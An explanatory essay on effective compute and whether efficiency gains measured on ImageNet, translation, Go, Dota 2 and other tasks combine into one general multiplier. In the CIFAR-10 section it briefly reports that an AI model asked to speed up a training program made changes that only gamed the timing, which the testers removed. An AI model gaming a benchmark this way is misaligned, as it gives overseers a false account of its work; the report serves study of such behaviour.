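# Whether efficiency gains measured in one domain add up to general effective compute

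## What effective compute is and what a single multiplier assumes

Effective compute measures the computing power used to build an AI model, adjusted for the quality of the methods. Two developers can use the same amount of computing power and end up with models of very different ability because one has a better design or cleaner data. Effective compute expresses that difference as extra computing power, so the developer with better methods might be counted as having used five times as much. Researchers use it to describe how AI has improved and to forecast how fast it will improve.

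### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program shows the network examples and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Nearly all of this work is adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and physical compute is usually measured as the total number of FLOP in a training run. For language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

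A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, measured on text it has not seen. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of problems, such as pictures to label or mathematics questions.

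Loss falls with size and data so regularly that researchers can fit a curve to it, known as a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the rest are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. If a developer divides a growing compute budget well between N and D, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Benchmark scores don't follow such a simple trend, partly because they can't exceed 100%.

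All of this concerns the compute needed to train a model, not the compute needed to run it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, studied training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about how much compute those systems would take to use. The two can change at different rates. Suppose a better design reaches the same loss with half the parameters. Since the best use of a compute budget scales model size and data together, the design also needs about half the tokens, so training takes about a quarter of the compute while each answer takes half. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use this reasoning to convert one kind of efficiency into the other, though they add that it covers only improvements that work by shrinking the model. Other techniques reduce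 the compute needed for training but increase the compute needed for each answer. For example, a system that drafts a hundred answers and submits the best one may match a much larger model with hardly any extra training, but it has to produce a hundred drafts every time.

### The efficiency gain as a function

Scores are hard to compare across domains because image classifiers are measured by accuracy, translation systems on their own scale, and game players by ratings. Even on one scale, gains of the same size are not always equally impressive. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. They therefore hold performance fixed and measure how much compute it takes to reach it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent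 gain and treat it as a "common currency" for improvements on different benchmarks.

The definition compares an old method, called the reference algorithm, with a new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives its most general form. The efficiency gain is a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the network's architecture and how the developer splits the budget between parameters and data. For a fair comparison, both methods should be tuned as well as possible, since a badly tuned old method makes the new one look better than it is.

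Effective compute is the efficiency gain times physical compute, f × C. In an invented example, the old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10²¹ FLOP and the new method reaches it with 2 × 10²⁰, so f(10²¹) = 5. A developer who spends 10²¹ FLOP on the new method then has an effective compute of 5 × 10²¹, measured in FLOP of the old method.

Strictly, the product in that last step should use the value of f at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the budget of the old-method run in the claim, but the comparison took place where the old method had used 10²¹ FLOP. If f is constant, this makes no difference. Hernandez and Brown allow the imaginary old-method run more compute, the parameters and data that go with more compute, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

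### Why one number is attractive

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the three factors add. In a made-up example, if software doubles in a year, chips give 1.25 times as many FLOP per dollar and spending quadruples, effective compute rises tenfold, or one order of magnitude, of which software contributes 0.3, chips 0.1 and spending 0.6. A forecaster can then measure hardware and software progress on one scale and ask how long a given increase will take. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out that forecasts of what would follow if AI systems took over AI research come out in these units almost automatically, because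 the natural estimate is a speed-up in algorithmic research.

Convenience is not the only reason to use a single number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a software gain lets a developer either spend less to reach the same capability or spend the same to reach a capability that would otherwise have needed a larger budget. If a change produces exactly the same trained model with half the arithmetic, the developer can afford the model that twice the budget would have bought, with the same strengths and weaknesses on every task. "Twice the compute" describes such a change literally, and much of the work on training methods plausibly comes close to this case.

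Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is far from acting like a single multiplier. The small model reaches a given capability with very little compute, partly because the usual count leaves out the compute used for the larger model. But Epoch AI notes that the saving does not extend to more capable models: if the largest existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation will not let a developer surpass it by using another 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, distillation, synthetic data and training in step-by-step reasoning now play a large part in AI development, so even the C in f × C takes some care to count.

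### Four conditions for a general multiplier

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models performance as Y = F(A × C), where A is the algorithmic multiplier and Y is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. F can be any smooth function. With many tasks, the natural extension is to write performance on task i as

gᵢ(Aᵢ × C)

where gᵢ is a rising curve peculiar to the task and Aᵢ is the efficiency gain on it. The curves may differ as much as they like. What a general multiplier requires is that one number A can stand in for all the Aᵢ. For that, the gain has to be the same for every task and at every scale of compute, gains that researchers measured separately have to multiply, and the old method has to be able to reach the new performance at some finite compute.

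#### The same gain on every task

Suppose the new method has a gain of 10 in programming and 2 in labelling images. An old-method run with ten times the compute would match it in programming but beat it on images, while a run with twice the compute would match it on images but do worse in programming. No old-method budget matches the new model on both tasks, so the new model's effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a task or a way of weighting tasks.

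The condition implies that two models with the same A × C should match each other's scores on every test, even if one relied on a huge cluster of chips and the other on clever design. Davidson and colleagues warn against expecting this of the techniques they study, which developers apply after the main training. Teaching a model to use a calculator may raise its score on an arithmetic benchmark as much as five times the compute would, but the extra compute would usually have helped with much else as well. An improvement's portability is the degree to which it gives similar gains on other tasks, and expressing improvements in a common unit does not guarantee it.

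#### The same gain at every scale

On a logarithmic plot of loss above E against compute, a constant gain means that the lines for the old and new methods are parallel. Suppose they are not: the old method's reducible loss falls as C to the power −p and the new method's as C to the power −q, with q larger than p. Setting the two equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − p/q)

with k a constant. When p = q the exponent is zero and the gain is k at any budget. When p is three quarters of q, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute, so that ten thousand times the compute makes the gain ten times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a starker hypothetical, a method worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵.

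When an improvement is scale-dependent, the terms in the sum of logarithms are no longer independent, because using more compute also raises the software term. A developer could make one such improvement and then only buy more chips, and the measured efficiency gain would still rise every year. The rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the largest gains in language modelling were scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against an old reference with a shallower line, but not at all against a recent one with a parallel line. Anyone who quotes such a gain therefore has to state the scale and the reference algorithm.

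#### Gains that multiply

If one technique halves the compute needed and another cuts it to a third, using both should cut it to a sixth. Whether the savings multiply this way depends on in what sense they were measured separately.

Efficiency gains measured by comparing whole methods in succession multiply by definition. If a second method matches the first with half the compute, and a third matches the second at that same performance with a third of the second's compute, the third needs a sixth of the original compute. Gains measured by ablation, which removes one component from a modern system to see how much worse it gets, may not multiply. Two components may fix the same fault, so that either one alone brings most of the benefit. Components may also suit some systems and not others. Gundlach and colleagues mention the optimiser Adam, which helps Transformers, the design behind current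 language models, while most of the best LSTMs, an older design, did without it. They compare ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did, and a tester who swapped parts one at a time in this way would give each modern part too much credit.

Multiplying the gains from individual components overstates the total gain when those gains overlap, and could understate it when one component only works alongside another. Measuring all the components together avoids both errors.

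#### A finite equivalent in the old method

A program that predicts each word from the four words before it will improve with more text and compute, but only up to a point, because it can never learn to supply a name that last appeared a page ago. If a newer model performs better than that limit, no amount of compute lets the old method match it, and f has no value there. People sometimes call such a gain infinite. An infinite gain can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and including even one makes an ordinary average infinite.

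Even when an older method could match a newer one with a finite amount of extra compute, the multiplier can be hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They guess that this could easily have needed a thousand times the compute or more. For brute-force search, an even older method, the factor would be astronomical. They doubt such numbers mean much and advise looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

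Davidson's framework explicitly assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to train AI that does essentially all cognitive work with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment. It models progress as improving and scaling the existing approach, and leaves out new paradigms. Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast that Davidson built on, gave some probability to the case that "no amount would be enough", according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

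Davidson and Houlden consider a paradigm change that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute". By definition, a more capable model has more effective compute, but Davidson explains that the size of the increase depends on which paradigm supplies the unit. If each doubling of compute under the new paradigm raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today, then four doublings of efficiency are a 16-fold gain measured in the new paradigm and a 10¹²-fold gain measured in the old one. If the old approach levels off before reaching the same capability, the gain can't be measured in the old paradigm at all.

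## The 44-fold gain in image classification

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test image classifiers. Its standard training set holds about 1.28 million pictures in a thousand categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than any earlier system, which greatly increased interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient one needed one forty-fourth as much as AlexNet, an efficiency gain of 44 with AlexNet as the reference algorithm.

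### Counting the operations

Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. This is the score of the AlexNet re-implementation they used; the original AlexNet paper reports 83%. They trained 15 well-known networks from open-source code, mostly with the default settings, and recorded when each one reached the target. The creators of a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, supplied its figures.

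Training goes through the whole set of pictures many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The compute is therefore the number of operations per picture times the number of pictures times the number of epochs. AlexNet takes 0.77 billion operations to label a picture. Training on that picture takes about three times as many, because the program also has to work out how to adjust the parameters, and AlexNet trained for 90 epochs:

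0.77 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

EfficientNet-b0 takes 0.39 billion operations per picture but needed only 4 epochs, which comes to 6.0 × 10¹⁵. Dividing the first total by the second gives 44. (These counts treat a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counts them separately and gets about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet. The ratio between two networks is the same either way.)

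The table shows every network that held the record, with dates from OpenAI's published list.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion operations per picture | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
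| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The gains came sometimes from less arithmetic per picture and sometimes from fewer passes through the training data. GoogLeNet does 2.6 times as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but needs far fewer passes. ShuffleNet cut the arithmetic sharply but needed three times as many passes as GoogLeNet. EfficientNet-b0 does nearly three times as much arithmetic per picture as ShuffleNet, but reached the target in a fifth of the passes that ShuffleNet v2 took. Only the saving per picture carries over to running the finished network. EfficientNet-b0 therefore takes 44 times less compute than AlexNet to train to AlexNet's level of accuracy, but only about half as much to run. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed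 to run a network separately, and found that it fell 18-fold in five years at that level of accuracy.

They estimated that training efficiency doubled every 16 months. Under Moore's law, with hardware efficiency doubling every two years, the gain over the same seven years would have been 11-fold.

Several better-known networks never held the record for least compute. VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the target, and ResNet-50 needed a little less than half as much as AlexNet, although both went on to reach much higher accuracy. The series tracks the network that needed the least compute to reach one fairly low level of performance.

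### How far the number moves

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Almost a third of AlexNet's training compute went to the last 0.3 percentage points, because accuracy improves quickly at the start of training and very slowly at the end. The newer networks passed the same accuracy while they were still improving quickly, so the comparison includes AlexNet's slow final stretch but not theirs. The doubling time is less sensitive because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. A 30-fold gain would lengthen it only to about 18 months.

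The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. The usual schedule cut it tenfold after every 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network they trained except AlexNet. The change often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 and made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. EfficientNet's creators also shortened the warm-up at the start of their run from five epochs to one.

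These adjustments are defensible, because AlexNet's designers tuned it for its own final accuracy, whereas nobody designed the newer networks to reach 79.1% quickly. Hernandez and Brown expect that more tuning of the newer networks could only increase the gain. Still, a choice that looks like a technical detail could change the result by as much as several years of measured progress.

Hernandez and Brown also measured the gain at a second target, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. They found a tenfold gain over about four years and a doubling time of 17 months. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the level of performance, and were surprised that the result was so close to the 16 months for the first target. But they call this a shallow investigation, and the figures don't fit together well. A tenfold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 or 15 months. OpenAI's list gives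 the compute of the two networks as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations). That is a ratio of 23 rather than 10, which would mean a doubling about every 11 months. So the second target only weakly supports the idea that the rate is the same at every level.

### Sixteen months or nine

In 2022 Epoch AI published another estimate for ImageNet, by its researchers Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked from published results instead of retraining networks. They collected about a hundred vision models, with the year, training compute and amount of data for each, and fitted accuracy as a product of two terms:

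accuracy = S(a₁ + a₂ × year + a₃ × log compute) × S(b₁ + b₂ × year + b₃ × log data)

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero and levels off. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute a developer uses. When accuracy is high, the formula is approximately a ceiling minus two terms, a power of compute and a power of data, much like the scaling law for language models.

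The doubling time comes from comparing a₂ with a₃. If publishing a year later raises the first term as much as multiplying compute by 2.5 does, then a year of better algorithms is equivalent to 2.5 times as much compute. In the fit, effective compute doubled about every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The fit assumes a constant rate because the data were too limited to show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

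Epoch AI also divided the credit for higher accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. The contribution of each depends on the others, so the split depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose better algorithms alone would add 10 percentage points, more compute alone would add 8, and both together would add 24. If algorithms are counted first, they get 10 points and compute gets 14. If compute is counted first, it gets 8 and algorithms get 16. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders, so here algorithms get 13 points and compute gets 11. With three factors, there are six orders to average.

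By this method, about 45% of the progress came from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. The shares depend a good deal on which two models one compares. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model that used far more compute and data. Because the shares are parts of a change in accuracy, multiplying them by physical compute does not give effective compute.

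Epoch AI attributes the difference between the 16-month and 9-month estimates to the choice of target. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, which makes better algorithms look less important, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one. In Epoch AI's illustration, the compute needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy, where only the best guess counts, halves every 7.7 months. It halves every 6.7 months at 80% and every 0.67 months at 88%, so the choice of target can change the estimate about tenfold.

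That can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is roughly 63%, near the easy end of this range, where the illustration already gives less than half of 16 months. The two studies also counted different things. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so a software library that runs the same operations faster on a chip doesn't affect their result. Epoch AI estimated the compute of some models from how long the chips had run, assuming they worked at a fixed fraction of their top speed. Faster libraries shorten the run, so they look like better algorithms. The AlexNet re-implementation that Hernandez and Brown used also probably started from better initial parameters than the original did, which made the reference algorithm stronger and the gain smaller.

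The estimates are statistically compatible, since 16 months lies well inside the interval from 4 to 25 months, but the interval is wide enough to include very different estimates. Forecasters still use the shorter figure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes it as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and Tadepalli (2026) also draws on it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

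### Whether the separate improvements multiply

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to a few ideas and give rough sizes for some of them. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, cut the compute needed to match one earlier network by a factor of 14. GoogLeNet, whose designers tried to leave out unneeded connections, gained a factor of 4.3 over AlexNet. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy gained a factor of 2.1. EfficientNet, which came partly from an automated search over designs, gained a factor of 1.8 over ShuffleNet v2. Multiplying these four factors gives about 230, more than five times the measured total, so the gains must overlap or depend on where researchers measured them.

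Hernandez and Brown warn that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. When they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet to measure its contribution, the network didn't learn at all. Measured this way, the gain from batch normalisation has no finite value, although they suspect that more carefully chosen initial parameters would have made training possible.

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, studied how improvements combine on a much smaller task. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Jordan measured how many epochs each technique saved when added to a simple version of the training method, and how many more the finished method needed without it. One technique, which sets most layers to pass their input through unchanged at the start of training, cut the simple version from 21 epochs to 18. Removing it from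 the finished method increased the number of epochs from 9.9 to 12.8. It saved about three epochs in both cases, a factor of 1.17 for the simple version and 1.29 for the finished method. All but one of the techniques saved a similar number of epochs in both cases, so the savings added up instead of multiplying.

Another of Jordan's results shows that, even within image classification, the gain from one small change can vary with both scale and task. Training programs usually mirror each picture at random, which leaves some pictures facing the same way for many epochs in a row. Jordan alternated the direction instead. In one set-up on CIFAR-10, this sped up training by 15% in a run of 10 epochs, 27% at 20, 38% at 40 and 102% at 80. On ImageNet, the speed-up was more than 25% when the program cropped pictures lightly, but there was no significant speed-up when it cropped them heavily.

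Other parts of the method carried over better. Jordan took the version tuned to reach 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ran it on three other small-image datasets with almost no adjustment. It scored at least slightly higher than a standard ResNet-18 on all three, though averaging its answers over several shifted and mirrored copies of each test image raised its scores somewhat.

The CIFAR-10 record has since become a test for AI systems that do research. Jordan's 2024 method took 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, and a later version took 2.59. The company Hiverge cut the time to 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gave Hiverge's program to Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, and asked it to make the program faster. After Fulcrum removed changes that only gamed the timing, the new version took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of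 7.6%. It trained on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later, a technique common in fast ImageNet training but absent from the public CIFAR-10 records. The technique therefore carried over from one vision task to another, though the gain was not necessarily the same size.

The CIFAR-10 training time fell from 3.29 to 1.828 seconds, a factor of 1.8 in a little over two years, which is much slower progress than either ImageNet estimate. The comparison is loose because the CIFAR-10 figures measure time rather than operations. Jordan mentions that smaller filters would cut the arithmetic of one version by almost 20% without making it any faster. CIFAR-10 is also a tiny task that people had already worked on for years, so progress on it is weak evidence about large vision models.

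### From 25 to 7.5 million

Hernandez and Brown used the ImageNet result for a much broader estimate: that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The number is the product of two others. OpenAI had found that the physical compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over the period, and ShuffleNet v2 had brought the gain at AlexNet's level to 25 by 2018:

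300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

The 300,000-fold increase comes from comparing systems that do different things. OpenAI's series starts with AlexNet and includes other image classifiers, the Atari player DQN, translation and speech recognition systems, and a program that played the video game Dota 2. It ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned to play Go (AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi). Reaching the 7.5 million figure therefore means applying a gain measured in labelling photographs to training runs for game-playing systems.

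The result would have been much smaller if the calculation had used only vision models. Xception, the largest image classifier among OpenAI's worked examples, used about 5 petaflop/s-days, roughly 900 times as much compute as AlexNet. Multiplying that ratio by 25 gives about 22,000, compared with 7.5 million. Most of the difference comes from switching to Go, where developers were willing to use far more compute.

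The estimate also extrapolates the gain across a very wide range of compute. ShuffleNet v2 reached the target with about 10¹⁶ operations, whereas a run 300,000 times the size of AlexNet's takes about 10²³. If the gain from better vision methods grows or shrinks with compute, a factor of 25 at the bottom of that range is weak evidence of the gain at the top.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that this was speculative. They define the capabilities of interest as those of systems near the peak size of 2018, such as AlphaZero, the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five and language systems. Under that definition the factor of 300,000 applies automatically, but the factor of 25 still has to serve as an estimate of the efficiency gain on each of those tasks. OpenAI's summary of the work compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in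 2012. A price index normally covers many goods, but this adjustment is based on a single task, image classification, which the largest users of compute had mostly moved away from.

The total is just as sensitive to the rate within vision. If efficiency doubled every nine months, the gain over six years would be about 256-fold and the total would be 77 million. The total would be about 2 million at one end of Epoch AI's interval and about 80 billion at the other.

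Hernandez and Brown give several warnings that matter for applying the factor of 25 to other tasks. They had only a few measurements, all on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which people agreed that AI had made great progress. They expect similar rates of improvement on similar tasks, but think the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning. Most of the techniques behind the ImageNet gain are not specific to images, which is some reason to expect them to help elsewhere.

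The measurements also cover only the final training run. An automated search for a good design may use far more compute than training the winner. One search in OpenAI's series trained 12,800 networks and used more than a hundred thousand times the compute of the EfficientNet-b0 run. But some improvements make training succeed with a wider range of settings, so fewer runs fail, and the measurements leave out that saving too.

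On balance, Hernandez and Brown believe that 25 is too low for the capabilities they had in mind. A series that starts with AlexNet, itself a breakthrough, leaves out the extra compute that older methods would have needed to match it. They suggest that new capabilities of this kind might add a factor of 100 or more, but this is a guess. They accept that some progress is specific to one domain, so vision may not represent the average, but they judge this the smaller effect. They also base their view on the faster gains they measured in translation, Go and Dota 2, although over much shorter periods.

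## Gains in translation, Go and Dota 2

To measure gains outside vision, Hernandez and Brown compared two translation systems with a later design, a Go program with its successor, and a Dota 2 program with a second run of the same project. Without training any new systems, they used estimates of each system's compute and worked out the point in training at which the newer system matched the older one.

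### Two translation results from one design

Both translation comparisons use WMT-14, a public benchmark for translating English into French. A system's BLEU score on it rises with the overlap between its wording and that of human translators. Seq2Seq, a neural translation system from 2014, scored 34.8 after about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. The smaller version of the Transformer, published in 2017, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in all and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

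4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

GNMT, a 2016 system from Google, set a harder target of 39.92. The larger version of the Transformer reached it after about 68% of its run:

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

The compute of the older systems is uncertain. For GNMT, Hernandez and Brown used an estimate from the Transformer paper. OpenAI's *AI and compute*, whose estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, bases its figure on 96 chips running for nine days. This gives about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would raise the gain from 9 to 13.

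The Seq2Seq figure is for an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that translate together, and is five times OpenAI's estimate for one such network. Ensembles use a lot of compute to gain a few points, so the reference algorithm was far from the most compute-efficient way to use the ideas of 2014. Dividing 61 by five would not correct for this, because a single network would have scored lower and the Transformer would have needed less compute to overtake it.

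The two results also aren't independent. Both end with the Transformer, so they measure one large improvement from two starting points.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Hernandez and Brown estimate that its successor AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the compute. AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

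4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes behind this gain. AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best network so far, and a newer network replaced it only after winning 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero dropped the test and always played with the latest network. A Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could also turn each position into eight training examples. Chess and shogi lack that symmetry, and AlphaZero did not use it even in Go. Hernandez and Brown do not say how much of the eightfold gain came from each change.

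The calculation may mix two versions of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero only with a version that had trained for three days, and AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer, and Hernandez and Brown don't specify which version the factor of 4.4 refers to. If it refers to the longer run, the calculation combines the training compute of a stronger version with the performance of a weaker one, and 8 is too high.

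### The second run of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that training it used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute over ten months. OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and game version. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five.

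The first run was long partly because the project kept changing. The developers altered the network, gave it control over more of the game, and had to keep up with new versions from the game's publisher. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so they edited the partly trained network to let it continue under the new conditions with the skill it already had. They did this, which they called surgery, more than twenty times in the first run, while Rerun didn't need it.

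Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have trained Rerun first, because its code and settings relied on what the developers had learned from OpenAI Five. The factor of five therefore comes from comparing a run that included much of the compute used to find a method with one that only repeated the finished method. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that changes to the game accounted for some of the original compute, though they could not determine how much.

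A factor of five is too low in one respect, because Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and so must have matched it before using all 150 petaflop/s-days. The repeated surgery seems to have kept OpenAI Five from reaching the level of skill that a fresh run could reach.

### Turning short periods into yearly rates

Gains over different periods can be compared by finding the constant yearly factor that would have produced each one. The table takes its periods from Hernandez and Brown, except for Dota 2, where the period comes from OpenAI's summary of their work.

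| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Yearly factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | AlexNet | EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Translation, BLEU 34.8 | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 3.9 |
| Translation, BLEU 39.92 | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 9 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 8 |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | Rerun | 5 | 3 months | 625 |

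The Dota 2 figure, a 625-fold gain per year, is not credible. If that rate held for two years, training a team able to beat the world champions would take about a fourteenth of the compute used to train AlexNet. The figure assumes another fivefold saving every quarter, but the first saving came from not repeating a long, indirect development process, which can happen only once.

The yearly rate of improvement depends as much on the dates chosen as on the size of the gain. Hernandez and Brown give the Dota 2 period as two months, which makes the yearly factor 15,625. Counting from the start of the original run in June 2018 to the end of Rerun makes the period about a year and the yearly factor about 5. The Go result has the same weakness. Silver and colleagues first described AlphaZero in December 2017, about two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and OpenAI's compute estimate for AlphaZero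 dates from May 2018. An eightfold gain in two months would equal a gain of about 262,000-fold in a year.

A single large gain gives a lower annual rate when it is averaged over a longer period. Had translation made no further progress in the three years after the Transformer, its 61-fold gain would have averaged about 2-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota 2 rates belong to "a different regime" from the others, since they cover short periods and come mostly from single research groups. They argue that either would still outpace vision with a further gain, over five years, of only 3-fold in Go or 5-fold in Dota 2. That is plausible, but it depends on later progress that they had not measured.

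Progress in games was also uneven long before neural networks dominated them. In a yearly challenge that ended in 2000, Go programs played strong young humans with a head start of extra stones. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the smallest head start with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but did not change during another three-year stretch. Over three decades, the average improvement was about one stone a year. In chess, nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump. The cause is hard to identify from one rating list because it introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time.

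### Longer records in chess and optimisation

Grace's report also covers factoring large numbers, physics simulations, machine learning, and two kinds of problem-solving software. Grace estimates that, overall, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware. Most of this evidence concerns the compute needed to run a program, because traditional chess engines and equation solvers have no training run. It is therefore only indirect evidence about training.

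For four decades, chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player beats another. Grace attributes roughly half of this to hardware, with wide uncertainty. Erdil gives a similar estimate in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*. On a 1997 home computer, the modern engine Stockfish 8 would have rated about 3,000, while the software of the day rated about 2,500. On a 2015 computer, Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. Better software therefore added about 500 points and better hardware about 400. By a rule of thumb that Grace found on chess forums, doubling the processor's speed adds 60 points, so the software gain equals a little over eight doublings, or about 1.4-fold a year. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites another analysis in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software.

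The fastest gains recorded over a long period are in mixed-integer programming. This means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a list of constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights. Hernandez and Brown extended an analysis of commercial solvers on 1,892 real problems, with hardware held fixed, and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That is 1.9-fold a year and nearly 700,000-fold in total. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar figure, 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015. Hernandez and Brown note that the original analysis came from the head of a solver company, who had a reason to show large gains.

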